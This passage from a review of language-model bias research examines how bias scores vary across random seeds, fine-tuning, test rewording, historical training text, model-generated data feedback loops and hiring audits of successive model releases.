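Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, trained nine new runs for each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. With the original models, they had fifty runs on the same English documents. Gender bias developed in broadly similar ways across the runs. Between steps 100 and 1,000 of 143,000, the models learned grammatical gender and suddenly began to prefer male words strongly. The CrowS-Pairs gender score rose less sharply around the same point. The researchers plotted the median and the middle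 half of the scores across seeds, and describe the variance as large. They suspect it comes from the small number and poor quality of the test items rather than real differences in bias, but they didn't test this.

Individual answers were unstable on ordinary tests too. Accuracy was consistent across seeds, with only two outliers among the fifty runs, but models with the same accuracy could get different questions right. On two sets of science questions, agreement between differently seeded models on individual answers, measured by Cohen's kappa, was only about 0.5, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

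The release also includes three 160-million-parameter models that differ from the original only in the order and grouping of the data, and three that differ only in their starting weights. Comparing the bias scores of the first three would be especially useful, because continued pretraining also starts from a fixed set of weights.

### Fine-tuning and repeated tests

Fine-tuning means training a pretrained model further for a particular purpose, such as following instructions. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky fine-tuned OLMo-7B and T5-11B on two collections of instructions, Tulu-2 and Flan, with three random seeds for each combination of model and collection. They measured 32 biases on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no systematic effect. Most are errors of judgment, such as giving too much weight to the first number mentioned, but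 two concern social groups. The table shows the scores for in-group bias, which means favoring members of one's own group.

| Model and instructions | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, Tulu-2 | 0.04 | 0.35 | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| OLMo, Flan | 0.42 | 0.11 | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| T5, Flan | −0.04 | −0.08 | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| T5, Tulu-2 | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.71 | 0.19 |

An auditor who tested only one T5 model trained on Flan would have found practically no in-group bias in the first but a lot in the third. Stereotyping varied much less, with standard deviations of 0.02 or 0.03 in three of the combinations and 0.15 in the fourth. The standard deviation of accuracy on a general knowledge test never exceeded 0.01.

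Itzhak and colleagues call the variation in bias moderate. Averaging over the seeds recovered part of the original pattern. Across the biases, the averages correlated with the scores of the developers' own fine-tuned versions at 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5. With only three runs, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from half the estimate to six times as large.

A measure taken inside the model appears to be much steadier. In *Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States*, Jeliński, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) used the numbers a model computes internally as it processes a sentence. They measured whether fine-tuning moved sentences about a social group closer to positive or to negative sentences. When they repeated the fine-tuning with different random seeds, the shift was nearly identical each time. This measure uses a different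 scale from the table, so the two results aren't directly comparable. It averages over many sentences and involves no generated answers, which removes two sources of noise.

Scores can vary even when nobody retrains the model. *Robust Bias Evaluation with FilBBQ* (2026) describes repeated runs of a Filipino question-answering test on the same models. On a prompt about stereotypes of gay people's interests, one model averaged 0.07, close to neutral, but two of its runs scored −1.00, one end of the scale. The paper therefore reports averages over several runs.

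Rewording a test can also change its scores. In *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), a language model rewrote the test texts three times, while the model under test, Gemma 3 12B, answered without randomness. The estimated gaps in acceptance rates had an average standard deviation of 0.64 percentage points across the three versions. For all nine characteristics tested, the gap had the same direction in every version, but its size could differ considerably. For example, the gap for applicants with better Spanish was 2.6, 1.4 and 0.7 points.

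Broad averages are steadier here too. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) reports the ratio of outcomes for Black and White people, averaged over many tasks and ways of signalling race. The ratio's standard deviation over three test runs was 0.002 for one open model and 0.015 for another.

### An unreliable test or a different model

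Psychologists check a test's reliability by giving it to the same people twice. In a 2022 paper on measuring bias, van der Wal and colleagues adapt this check, called test-retest reliability, to language models. Researchers can repeat the training with a new random seed, or train two models on separate random samples of the same collection of text. The samples should contain about the same bias, so the two models should get about the same score.

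When models trained on the same data with different random seeds get different bias scores, the test may be unreliable, or chance in training may have made one model more biased than the other. Earlier studies that van der Wal and colleagues cite found high consistency across seeds for older word representations, which give each word a fixed set of numbers, but low consistency for BERT.

If chance in training changes a model's bias, every retrained model needs its own audit, even if the training text is the same. If the scores vary because the test is noisy, repeating it will mostly produce another noisy number. The MultiBERTs experiment suggests that at least one difference between models is real, because the outlying model still stood out after 25 new runs of the additional program. But every run used the same 60 occupations, so that model might not have stood out on a different test.

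Van der Wal and colleagues also suggest comparing models trained on text from adjacent months, on the assumption that language hardly changes from one month to the next. The quarterly TimeLMs scores come close to this design. Their movement could reflect an unreliable test or changing attitudes on Twitter, depending on which one is assumed to be stable. Repeated runs on the same quarter's text would help show which explanation is right.

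### Why averages are steadier than single items

Chance pushes some items up and others down, so much of the variation cancels out in an average. How much of it cancels depends on whether the items move independently:

SD of the average = s × √((1 − ρ) / N + ρ)

Here s is the standard deviation of a single item, N is the number of items and ρ is the average correlation between their movements. Suppose 923 professions each have a standard deviation of 0.5. If they move independently, their average has a standard deviation of 0.016. If the average correlation between them is 0.1, that standard deviation is 0.16, ten times as large, and adding more professions would barely reduce it. Professions could move together if, for example, a run happened to produce a general preference for "he", which would raise the ratio for every profession.

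When a test has many items, even a tiny correlation between them can make the score vary much more. In the TimeLMs scores, the race-colour category of CrowS-Pairs varied 2.7 times as much as it would if its 516 pairs were independent coin tosses. An average correlation of about 0.01 between pairs is enough to produce that.

Ratios like Tang and Jiang's also exaggerate small changes in probability. If the probability of "she" falls from 2% to 1% and that of "he" stays the same, the ratio of "he" to "she" doubles. This may explain part of the large variation between their checkpoints.

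### Defects of the stereotype pairs

Bad test items make the noise worse. *In-Depth Look at Word Filling Societal Bias Measures* (2023) cites a 2021 review by Su Lin Blodgett and colleagues, who judged only 3% of the CrowS-Pairs items they examined to be acceptable. If that share held for all 1,508 pairs, about 45 would be acceptable, fewer than the disability category has now.

An example pair in *The BIAS Detection Framework* (2024) shows how an item can fail to measure bias. It contrasts "Fat people can never really be attractive" with the same sentence about thin people. Hardly anyone would write the second sentence, so a model may prefer the first simply because it is more familiar, which doesn't tell us much about how the model would treat a fat person.

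In an earlier check by Nangia and colleagues, who created CrowS-Pairs, crowdworkers judged 80% of its pairs valid, compared with 62% for StereoSet. This doesn't directly contradict the 3%, because different judges applied different standards. Crowdworkers can recognize a familiar stereotype without asking whether the second sentence makes a sensible comparison.

Other researchers have since revised CrowS-Pairs and removed items that Blodgett and colleagues had criticized. *BLOOM* (2022), which introduced a large multilingual model, used a revised version with 321 gender pairs instead of the original 262. The paper cautions that this version fixes only some of the problems, that the original validation doesn't automatically apply to it, and that its scores are harder to compare with earlier ones. The survey *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) still considers CrowS-Pairs a sound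 test, but recommends reporting each category separately and interpreting the gender results with care. It analyzes word associations in the sentences, so it doesn't answer the objection that scores vary from run to run.

Using the same flawed pairs on both dates solves only part of the problem. If a flawed pair always favors the same side, its effect cancels out in the difference between the two scores. But if a pair provides no real basis for preferring either sentence, a slight change in the model's weights can reverse the result, and that reversal will look like a change in bias.

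### Whether the scores predict behavior

Even a repeatable score is of little use if it is unrelated to how a model treats people. Van der Wal and colleagues cite several studies in which bias measures meant to capture the same thing didn't rise and fall together. They also cite a 2021 paper by Seraphina Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues that compared measures of bias inside many trained models with bias in applications. According to Jeliński and colleagues, the paper found no correlation that held reliably across tasks and languages.

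Jeliński and colleagues consider the question open. They note that the strongest negative results come from older fixed word representations, and that in another study, reducing bias in a model before fine-tuning also reduced it afterwards. In their own experiments, the internal shift correlated with the change in biased output in 15 of 18 settings, with correlations as strong as 0.84 in absolute value. However, they fine-tuned the models on harmful examples, so the changes were probably much larger than a routine update would cause. For Gemma, the smallest of their three models, the correlation was weak throughout and practically zero in one setting.

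Noise can also hide a connection between a test's scores and a model's behavior, because it lowers the correlation between them. If two runs of a test correlate at 0.60, the test's correlation with a perfectly measured behavior can't be expected to exceed 0.77, the square root of 0.60. Some of the weak correlations may therefore reflect poor measurement rather than the absence of a link. Either way, the score from an old audit is a poor guide to what the model will do.

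### What this means for the quarterly scores

The standard deviations of the quarterly TimeLMs scores are in percentage points of sentence pairs, so they can't be compared directly with most of these results. Tang and Jiang used ratios, Sellam and colleagues used a correlation, and Itzhak and colleagues used a scale from −1 to 1. The closest match is the gender score in *PolyPythias*, which is also a percentage of pairs. But unlike the TimeLMs models, those models generate text, were trained from random weights, and were scored on a revised version of the test with a different formula.

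A single TimeLMs update probably adds less noise than a complete new training run, because it starts from fixed weights and changes them only slightly. But chance shifts can still accumulate over the series. If they are independent and the score doesn't tend to return to its earlier level, ten updates produce a typical drift of √10, or about 3.2, times the shift from one update. The StereoSet religion score rose by 12 points over the series. Chance shifts of 3.8 points per update, equivalent to only three of the 79 religion pairs, would typically produce a drift of that size.

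We don't know whether the shifts really are that large, because no one has retrained a quarterly model on the same quarter's tweets. Zhou and colleagues cited the cost of training, but a single update takes much less computation than the original model. The first 90 million tweets took fifteen days, so if training time is proportional to the number of tweets, repeating an update of 4.2 million would take about 17 hours on the same machines. Five or ten repeats from the same starting weights would give a first estimate of how much a quarterly score changes by chance.

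## Whether bias in the training text changes and models follow it

If newer text changes a model's bias, the way people write about social groups should have changed first. Zhou and colleagues checked this for Twitter and found that the tone of tweets mentioning particular groups changed between quarters, but the models' bias scores didn't clearly change with it. Over decades, both the text and the models change more. Text written by language models may be a newer source of change, because it is now part of the web text that developers use to train later models.

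### The tone of tweets about different groups

Zhou and colleagues drew up word lists for eight groups: women, men, Black people, White people, Christians, Jews, the young and the old. For women and men, they used 50 popular American baby names each. They then ran a sentiment classifier, a program that labels each tweet as positive, negative or neutral, on the tweets containing these words. A group's negativity score is

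negativity score = 100 × negative tweets / (negative tweets + positive tweets)

Neutral tweets don't count. If a group's words appear in 600 negative, 400 positive and 3,000 neutral tweets, its score is 60.

Zhou and colleagues treat a score of 50 as unbiased, as on the stereotype pairs. But if 60% of all non-neutral tweets are negative, a group that scores 60 is being treated as average. Comparing two groups in the same quarter is therefore more informative than comparing either with 50. The classifier may also be biased. Earlier research that Zhou and colleagues cite found bias in several such classifiers, more often by race than by gender.

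Over the eleven quarters, the score for female names ranged from 58.0 to 64.0 and the score for male names from 29.8 to 32.7. To see how much of this variation could come from the choice of tweets, the researchers drew five random subsets from the first quarter of 2020, each with a fifth of that quarter's tweets.

| Tweets from January to March 2020 | Female names | Male names |
|---|---|---|
| Whole quarter | 62.05 | 30.17 |
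| Random subset 1 | 62.15 | 59.89 |
| Random subset 2 | 62.36 | 60.34 |
| Random subset 3 | 61.99 | 60.19 |
| Random subset 4 | 62.36 | 60.21 |
| Random subset 5 | 62.18 | 59.96 |

The standard deviation across the subsets was 0.16 for female names and 0.19 for male names. Across the eleven quarters, it was 2.03 for female names and 0.84 for male names. Zhou and colleagues conclude that bias in the text does vary over time.

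The figures for female names support a real change in tone. Random fifths of a quarter's text scored close to the whole quarter, and the score varied about twelve times as much over time as between these subsets. The figures for male names can't all be right. The average score of the random fifths should be close to the whole quarter's score, but it is 60.1 and the whole quarter's is 30.2.

The subset average is almost exactly twice the quarterly figure, so a calculation error is a more likely explanation than sampling chance. If the error halved every quarterly figure for male names, their true average would be 62.1, slightly above the 61.5 for female names. The finding that Twitter users consistently wrote more positively about men would then disappear. It isn't clear which set of figures is wrong, so neither the male scores nor the gap between women and men is reliable.

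Even the change for female names may not reflect a change in attitudes towards women. Some of the names, such as Grace, Ivy and Violet, are also ordinary words. News about one famous person can also affect the score. For example, Elizabeth is on the list, and Queen Elizabeth II died in September 2022, the last month of the series.

### Where the models didn't follow the tweets

For race, the negativity scores of typically Black and typically White names both fell between June 2020 and June 2021, and both rose between December 2021 and September 2022. The models' race-colour score on CrowS-Pairs instead stayed level until March 2021 and peaked in December 2021. Both groups of names had negativity scores above 50, but on CrowS-Pairs the models leaned against the stereotype in every quarter except one.

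The pattern for religion was similar. Words for Christians and Jews had high negativity scores, but the models leaned against religious stereotypes on CrowS-Pairs. Age was the only category where Zhou and colleagues pointed to the text and the models changing together. The negativity score for words about old people and the models' age score both rose between December 2021 and March 2022. With ten quarter-to-quarter changes and several groups to compare, one such match could easily be a coincidence.

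The models may still have followed the text despite these differences, because the two scores measure different things. A stereotype pair compares two groups, so if tweets about both become more negative, the model's preference may not change. The word lists also cover only two groups per type of bias, while the religion pairs cover more. And a tweet can be negative without being hostile to the group it mentions. The list for Jews includes "anti-jewish", so a tweet condemning an anti-Jewish attack can raise the negativity score for Jews.

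The models also retain what they learned from earlier tweets, whereas the negativity score describes only the newest quarter. The scored tweets are not exactly the ones used in training, either. Zhou and colleagues list 7.9 million tweets for the first quarter of 2020 and 18.7 million for the first quarter of 2022, but each TimeLMs update through 2021 used only 4.2 million. They compare the curves without calculating a correlation between them. A better test would check whether the difference in negativity between two groups predicts the model's score in the same quarter or the next.

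### A century of word associations

There is better evidence over longer periods that changes in text show up in what a program learns from it. Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2017) used word embeddings in *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes*. This older technique gives each word a fixed list of numbers based on the words that occur near it. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar numbers, so researchers can treat words as points in space and measure the distances between them.

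To measure gender bias, they averaged the points for words such as "she" and "woman", did the same for men, and compared how far each average lay from a list of occupations:

bias = average over occupations of (distance to men − distance to women)

A positive result means the occupations are closer to women, and a negative result means they are closer to men. The researchers applied this measure to embeddings for each decade of the twentieth century, which others had made from American books and other historical texts.

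In every decade from 1910 to 1990, the words for occupations with a larger share of women in the United States census were closer to the words for women. A bias of −0.05 corresponded to an occupation in which about 12% of workers were women, whichever decade the text came from. The average bias moved steadily towards zero between the 1950s and the 1990s, as more women entered these occupations. The association of occupations with Asian Americans also rose with their share of the workforce.

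The embeddings reflected stereotypes as well as employment. In modern news text, people's ratings of occupations as stereotypically male or female explained 66% of the variation in bias, and the actual share of women in each occupation explained 41%. When Garg and colleagues put both into one statistical model, only the ratings still predicted bias. The adjectives most closely associated with women also changed, from "charming", "placid" and "delicate" in 1910 to "maternal", "morbid" and "artificial" in 1990. The largest shift came in the 1960s and 1970s, during the women's movement.

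This is stronger evidence than the Twitter comparison because the census is an independent check and each decade has its own embedding. But word embeddings, which represent each word as a fixed list of numbers, are much simpler than today's models. A language model may not follow a smaller change over a few months, even though embeddings followed a social trend over eighty years.

### Language models for different decades

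COHABERT is a series of RoBERTa models trained on the Corpus of Historical American English, with one model per decade from 1810 to 2000. Zhou and colleagues scored all of them with AULA on the same stereotype pairs as the Twitter models. The last column gives the same coin-toss benchmark as the table of quarterly scores.

| Collection | Type of bias | Mean | SD over decades | Coin-toss SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
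| CrowS-Pairs | Sexual orientation | 54.64 | 12.74 | 5.4 |
| | Disability | 40.50 | 12.32 | 6.3 |
| | Socioeconomic status or occupation | 47.24 | 8.54 | 3.8 |
| | Religion | 38.38 | 8.47 | 4.7 |
| | Race or colour | 50.56 | 8.21 | 2.2 |
| | Physical appearance | 47.46 | 7.89 | 6.3 |
| | Nationality | 48.40 | 7.02 | 4.0 |
| | Age | 48.16 | 6.45 | 5.4 |
| | Gender | 45.74 | 2.65 | 3.1 |
| | All | 47.83 | 3.59 | 1.3 |
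| StereoSet | Religion | 57.15 | 7.65 | 5.6 |
| | Gender | 47.86 | 3.88 | 3.1 |
| | Profession | 50.69 | 2.24 | 1.8 |
| | Race | 49.30 | 2.20 | 1.6 |
| | All | 49.94 | 1.11 | 1.1 |

Every type of bias varied more than in the quarterly series. On CrowS-Pairs, six of the nine types varied 1.8 to 3.7 times as much as coin tosses would, whereas only race-colour stood out in this way in the quarterly series. The differences between these models are therefore too large to come only from changed preferences on a few closely balanced sentence pairs.

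Still, the increase is small for such a long period. COHABERT spans 190 years, 76 times as long as the two and a half years of the Twitter series. If the Twitter models' overall CrowS-Pairs score drifted at random, with no tendency to return to its earlier level, its SD would grow with the square root of time, from 1.41 to about 12 over 190 years. COHABERT's SD is 3.59, and on StereoSet the overall SD is practically the same in both series. The models and texts are too different for an exact comparison, but this suggests that many of the quarterly changes reverse rather than add up.

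The test sentences date from around 2020, so they may also hide some of the historical change. A model that has learned little about a modern stereotype will rate neither sentence in a pair as consistently more likely, which would give scores near 50, where the StereoSet average lies. Gender scores barely varied on CrowS-Pairs, although Garg and colleagues found large changes in how writers described women. A stable score on modern sentences is therefore poor evidence that nineteenth- and twentieth-century texts portrayed a group the same way.

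### Novels by decade

Madhusudan and colleagues trained three different models on novels from each decade, so readers can check whether all three picked up the same trend. The table compares the 1950s and 2010s versions of each model on prompts about the CEO of a company and a brilliant mathematician.

| Model | CEO is a man | CEO is a woman | Mathematician is Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 60% → 42% | 8% → 22% | 28% → 6% |
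| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 60% → 42% | 20% → 22% | 20% → 34% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 70% → 46% | 14% → 30% | 14% → 10% |

The share of male CEOs fell in all three models. The share of Black mathematicians clearly fell only in Llama, and it rose in Gemini. Madhusudan and colleagues link the fall to the underrepresentation of Black people in science in recent literature. The mathematician results contradict their statement that the trends are consistent across the models.

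With fifty answers per prompt, the difference between two decades has a sampling standard error of about ten points when the shares are near 50%. Llama's 18-point fall in the share of male CEOs is therefore not convincing on its own. The average fall across the three models is 20 points, with a standard error of about six, which is hard to explain by the sampling of answers. These standard errors don't include variation from the random seed, because there was only one copy of each model for each decade. GPT-4 sorted the answers and made some mistakes, getting 46 of 50 right in a check against human judgment.

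The word "CEO" doesn't occur in the 1950s novels, which is another reason not to read the CEO figures as a direct record of the novels. When Madhusudan and colleagues made word embeddings from those books, they got no result for "CEO". They regard it as an advantage that a fine-tuned model can answer anyway, but it must then combine what it learned from the novels about men, women and work with what it had learned about CEOs in pretraining. Its answers show that the novels changed the model, but they don't show how often 1950s novelists wrote about male CEOs.

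### Why decades move scores more than quarters

Social change accounts for some of the difference. Women's employment and attitudes to homosexuality changed greatly during the twentieth century, while most of what people write about a group stays similar from one quarter to the next. Vocabulary, subjects and style also change, which can affect the probability a model assigns to a test sentence even if attitudes stay the same.

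How the models are trained also matters. Each quarterly Twitter update builds on a version trained on the previous period's text, while the embeddings and the models trained on novels do not. But COHABERT is also trained continuously, and its scores still varied more than the Twitter models' did, so the training method can't be the whole explanation.

Part of the larger variation is noise from sparse historical text. When a word is rare, a few sentences can determine the result. Garg and colleagues had to drop 70 of 300 adjectives for this reason. In the embeddings that Madhusudan and colleagues made from 64 novels of the 1950s, "nurse" was closer to women than to men, with values between −0.43 and −0.48 however many neighbouring words the program considered. The comparison between non-binary people and men changed from 0.01 to −0.25 when the program considered fifteen neighbouring words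 instead of five. These novels contain little text about non-binary people, and the program can't easily distinguish singular "they" from plural "they".

COHABERT's largest SDs, for sexual orientation and disability, are as consistent with noise as with real historical change. Both bias types have few test pairs, and much of their modern vocabulary is rare in older texts. Researchers could separate noise from change by training several models on different random halves of the same decade's text and comparing their scores. Zhou and colleagues ran a similar control on the tweets, but not on the models.

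### Text written by earlier models

Web text is now changing because language models write or edit some of it, independently of any change in people's attitudes. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) examined 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl and corrected for errors in AI-writing detectors. They estimate that about 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text that a language model had written or edited, up from almost none before 2022. Since January 2025 the share has grown by 8.1 percentage points a year. It was 27.5% on the sites with the fewest important links and 11.6% on the best-connected ones, so the amount in a training set depends on which sites the developer selects.

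If models exaggerate the stereotypes in their training text and their successors learn from the result, bias could grow with each generation. Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, worked out when this growth stops. In their setting, each round adds m new examples from people and k from the current model to the training data. If one round of training makes the model at most δ more biased than its data, then under their assumptions the total growth over any number of rounds is at most

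δ × (m + k) / m

When half of the new examples come from the model, the limit is 2δ, and when 80% do, it is 5δ. At 24%, the estimated share of web pages that come from models, it would be about 1.3δ. That last figure is only a rough guide, because the proof assumes that the human examples don't change over time, and a share of pages isn't the same as a share of training text.

How the model chooses its output affects δ. Taori and Hashimoto give the example of pictures of female health workers who could be doctors or nurses, in a dataset with twice as many nurses as doctors. A model that always picks the most likely label labels them all as nurses. A model that picks labels at random, in the same proportions as its training data, labels two thirds of them as nurses and leaves the balance unchanged.

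Their experiments' results differed accordingly. In one, a model labelled people in pictures of activities that the dataset associated mainly with women. About 70% of these people were labelled female in the original data, but the first model already labelled 90% of them female. After 16 rounds, the share was 97% when the model supplied 80% of new labels, and 95% when it supplied half. In another experiment, GPT-2, an early text-generating model, completed sentences by choosing words partly at random. The share of toxic completions was 14.5% both at the start and after 13 rounds, although the model wrote 80% of the new text.

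A more recent experiment directly measured social bias in a text-generating model. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026), Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model, on 27,752 biographies written by people, then on biographies it had generated itself, for five rounds. In the "seeded" version, the model continued the first 30 tokens of a real biography. In the "few-shot" version, it wrote a whole biography after seeing three real ones. The researchers either kept training the same model or restarted from the same point in each round.

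The researchers measured bias by asking the model which of two professions matched a real biography, then comparing how often it was right for women and for men. The table shows the typical accuracy gap across 28 professions, in percentage points, calculated as the square root of the average squared gap.

| Round | Seeded, continued | Few-shot, continued | Seeded, restarted | Few-shot, restarted |
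|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (human text) | 13.2 | 13.2 | 13.2 | 13.2 |
| 1 | 15.8 | 16.4 | 17.5 | 16.4 |
| 2 | 15.4 | 18.8 | 17.4 | 16.4 |
| 3 | 15.9 | 15.6 | 14.2 | 18.2 |
| 4 | 20.4 | 13.9 | 18.3 | 19.7 |
| 5 | 19.4 | 13.5 | 17.9 | 18.9 |

All twenty results after round 0 are higher than the starting value, while in a control that trained repeatedly on human biographies the gap stayed at about 11 to 13 points. Training on its own output therefore probably made this model more biased. But the gap didn't grow steadily, and in the few-shot version with continued training it returned almost to its starting value.

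That return is not good news, because the model had become much worse overall by then. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, had fallen from 42% to 25%, the level expected from guessing. The closer a model is to guessing, the less it can treat women and men differently. Proskurina and colleagues argue that bias rises before the usual signs of decline appear. The first round supports this, since the gap widened in all four versions while MMLU scores fell by less than two points, but in later rounds the two changes overlap.

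The gaps for individual professions changed erratically. In the seeded version with continued training, the gap for physicians went from 15 points to 29, 15, 5, 44 and 12. The share of CrowS-Pairs gender pairs on which the model preferred the stereotype didn't rise steadily either, and in that version it ended slightly below its starting value. So whether bias grew depends partly on the test. Without repeated runs from different random seeds, it is also impossible to tell how much of the difference between the four versions is due to chance.

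Kattamuri, Vats and colleagues (2025), in *Equilibrium Dynamics and Mitigation of Gender Bias in Synthetically Generated Data*, argue that bias moves towards a level typical of the model instead of growing without limit. They gave Google's Gemma-2-2b-it sets of prompts with low, medium or high gender bias, had it write new prompts from them, and repeated this for three generations. By one measure, bias rose from 0.080 to 0.109 in the low-bias set and fell from 0.273 to 0.203 in the high-bias set.

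The evidence for a common level is weak. At the end, the high set was still almost twice as biased as the low one. The first generation had about 50 prompts, so a value of 0.080 means only about four biased prompts. A second measure, which counted stereotypical combinations of pronouns and occupations, rose in the low and medium sets and hardly changed in the high one. Most importantly, the researchers never retrained the model. They tested only half of the feedback loop, in which a fixed model rewrites its own text.

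These results don't yet allow a forecast for commercial models. *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs* (2025) reports that the size and direction of the shift depend on features of the training data. Commercial developers mix in human text, filter what they collect and add post-training. The obvious experiment would be to train the same model on web text from before and after AI writing became common, with several seeds for each, and compare the bias scores. The public Common Crawl collection for continually updated models ends in July 2024. Going by the growth rates that Visokay and colleagues report, less than a tenth of pages contained AI writing by then, so the experiment would need newer text.

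## Comparisons of successive model releases

Most users encounter retraining when a new release replaces an older model. Researchers who compared such releases found large differences in bias scores, but whether newer models scored better or worse depends on the test. In the largest hiring audit, the only model from 2023 favored White-coded names and no later model did. OpenAI's later models rarely gave a stereotyped answer to a direct question about social groups, but when they simulated decisions, the results still differed by group. None of these comparisons shows how much newer training text contributed to the differences, because developers change many other things between releases.

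### Fourteen models and the same job applicants

Gao and colleagues gave 14 models from eight developers the same prompt for a yes-or-no hiring task. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of fictitious applicants who differed only in name, for 6,006 entry-level jobs in the United States. The researchers set each model to give its most likely answer instead of choosing words partly at random.

In the table, a positive race gap means the model favored White-coded names, and a positive gender gap means it favored men. The gender gaps come from another 48,048 pairs per model, and Grok has no gender result.

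| Model | Release | "Yes" answers | Race gap in points (95% interval) | Gender gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 91% | +2.12 (+1.82 to +2.43) | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Mar 2024 | 25% | −0.35 (−0.73 to +0.02) | −5.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Jul 2024 | 48% | −0.61 (−0.87 to −0.35) | −1.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Jul 2024 | 42% | −3.01 (−3.50 to −2.51) | −0.84 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Oct 2024 | 46% | −0.70 (−0.94 to −0.44) | −0.41 |
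| Llama-3.3-70B | Nov 2024 | 52% | −0.16 (−0.40 to +0.07) | −0.53 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | Jun 2025 | 40% | −0.37 (−0.73 to −0.01) | −0.03 |
| GPT-oss-120b | Aug 2025 | 13% | −0.16 (−0.61 to +0.27) | −0.68 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Aug 2025 | 44% | −1.04 (−1.42 to −0.66) | −2.12 |
| Grok-4.1-fast | Nov 2025 | 58% | −0.40 (−0.75 to −0.07) | – |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Feb 2026 | 49% | −1.04 (−1.32 to −0.73) | −0.63 |
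| GPT-5.4-mini | Mar 2026 | 78% | −0.14 (−0.48 to +0.21) | +0.11 |
| Gemma-4-31B | Mar 2026 | 53% | −0.67 (−0.87 to −0.47) | −0.18 |
| GLM-5.1 | Apr 2026 | 65% | −1.60 (−1.91 to −1.29) | −0.67 |

The dates are those in the paper, and the one for Claude Haiku 4.5 is probably a year too early.

GPT-3.5-turbo's gap is 2.12 points. Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters reported a smaller gap of 1.6 points for human employers in 2022, after an experiment with about 83,000 applications to large American companies. All 13 later models have a negative gap, and seven of these gaps remain statistically significant after a correction for the greater risk of chance findings when testing 14 models.

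The gender results look similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favored men, ten of the twelve later models favored women, and the other two showed no clear gap. Scores for OpenAI's three main models went from +2.12 to −0.61 to −0.14 on race, and from +1.92 to −1.85 to +0.11 on gender. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers first used post-training to counter the bias from pretraining text, overcorrected, and then came closer to neutral as their methods improved.

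### Weaknesses in the evidence for a reversal

The first half of the reversal depends on one model. Other audits of models from 2023 or earlier had mixed results. Gao and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Akshaj Veldanda and colleagues that found no detectable bias by race or gender in a few models. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) lists a 2023 paper by Alex Tamkin and colleagues among the audits that found favoritism toward women and minorities. That paper predates any model from 2024, so at least one earlier model already favored minorities.

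Model size may affect the race gap as much as release date does. Meta released the two Llama models four months apart, one with 8 billion parameters and one with 70 billion. Their race gaps differ by 2.85 points, slightly more than the 2.73-point difference between GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o-mini. The audit includes no two models of the same size from the same developer that were released in different years.

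Later models are not generally closer to neutral either. The average race gap is about −1.0 points for 2024 models, −0.5 for 2025 models and −0.9 for 2026 models. GLM-5.1, the newest model, has the second-largest gap in favor of Black-coded names. Only OpenAI's sequence fits the idea of an overcorrection that later faded, and it includes only three models.

Base rates also complicate the comparison. GPT-3.5-turbo returned "yes" for 91% of applicants, rejecting about 10% of those with Black-coded names and 8% of those with White-coded names. Measured by the odds of a "yes", this gap was considerably larger than any in the later models. The odds were about 1.3 times as high for White-coded names with GPT-3.5-turbo, and about 1.13 times as high for Black-coded names with Llama-3.1-8B. In percentage points, however, Llama-3.1-8B's gap was larger than GPT-3.5-turbo's.

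A model with a gap near zero can still respond to names. GPT-5.4-mini gave the two applicants different answers in 1,775 pairs, compared with 1,396 for GPT-3.5-turbo, but the differences went in each direction almost equally often. Some of them may reflect associations with particular names rather than race, and some may be noise. Gao and colleagues don't report how often a model changes its answer when it sees the same profile twice.

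The callback rates also suggest that something besides the names varied. GPT-oss-120b's rate was 13% in the race test and 45% in the gender test, although the prompt was the same and the researchers built the profiles in the same way. GPT-4o-mini's rate rose from 48% to 57%. The paper doesn't explain these differences. If the conditions of a run can triple the callback rate, they might also move a gap between groups by a percentage point or two.

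### Audits that found no gap

Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether Martin Lukk's finding about charitable aid also held in hiring, lending and medical triage. Lukk had found that models favored minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalized some of them when ranking them side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran specified their main test before collecting any data, then sent 40,726 requests to five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

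They didn't find this pattern. None of their 36 planned comparisons was statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. In the yes-or-no hiring task, the gap between Black- and White-coded names was 0.2 points, and the 95% interval included zero. When the models rated applicants from 1 to 5, those with Black-coded names scored 0.047 points higher, but this difference was also not significant after correction.

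Qwen3.5-397B appears in both audits. Gao and colleagues measured a gap for it of 1.04 points in favor of Black-coded names, larger than any gap in the other audit's interval. But that interval covers all five models together, so Qwen could still have a gap that the others offset. The tasks also differ. Vohra and Ravikiran used only 12 hiring profiles, and a name can change a yes-or-no answer only when the decision is close.

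When they reworded the instructions in their own work, applicants with Black-coded names seemed to lose 0.32 rating points. The apparent loss arose because these names had been assigned to weaker applications, which averaged 2.96 under the original wording, against 3.39 for the applications with White-coded names. On shared applications, the effect of the new wording was −0.01. An auditor who repeats an audit on a new release and assigns names to profiles differently could mistake such an imbalance for a change in the model.

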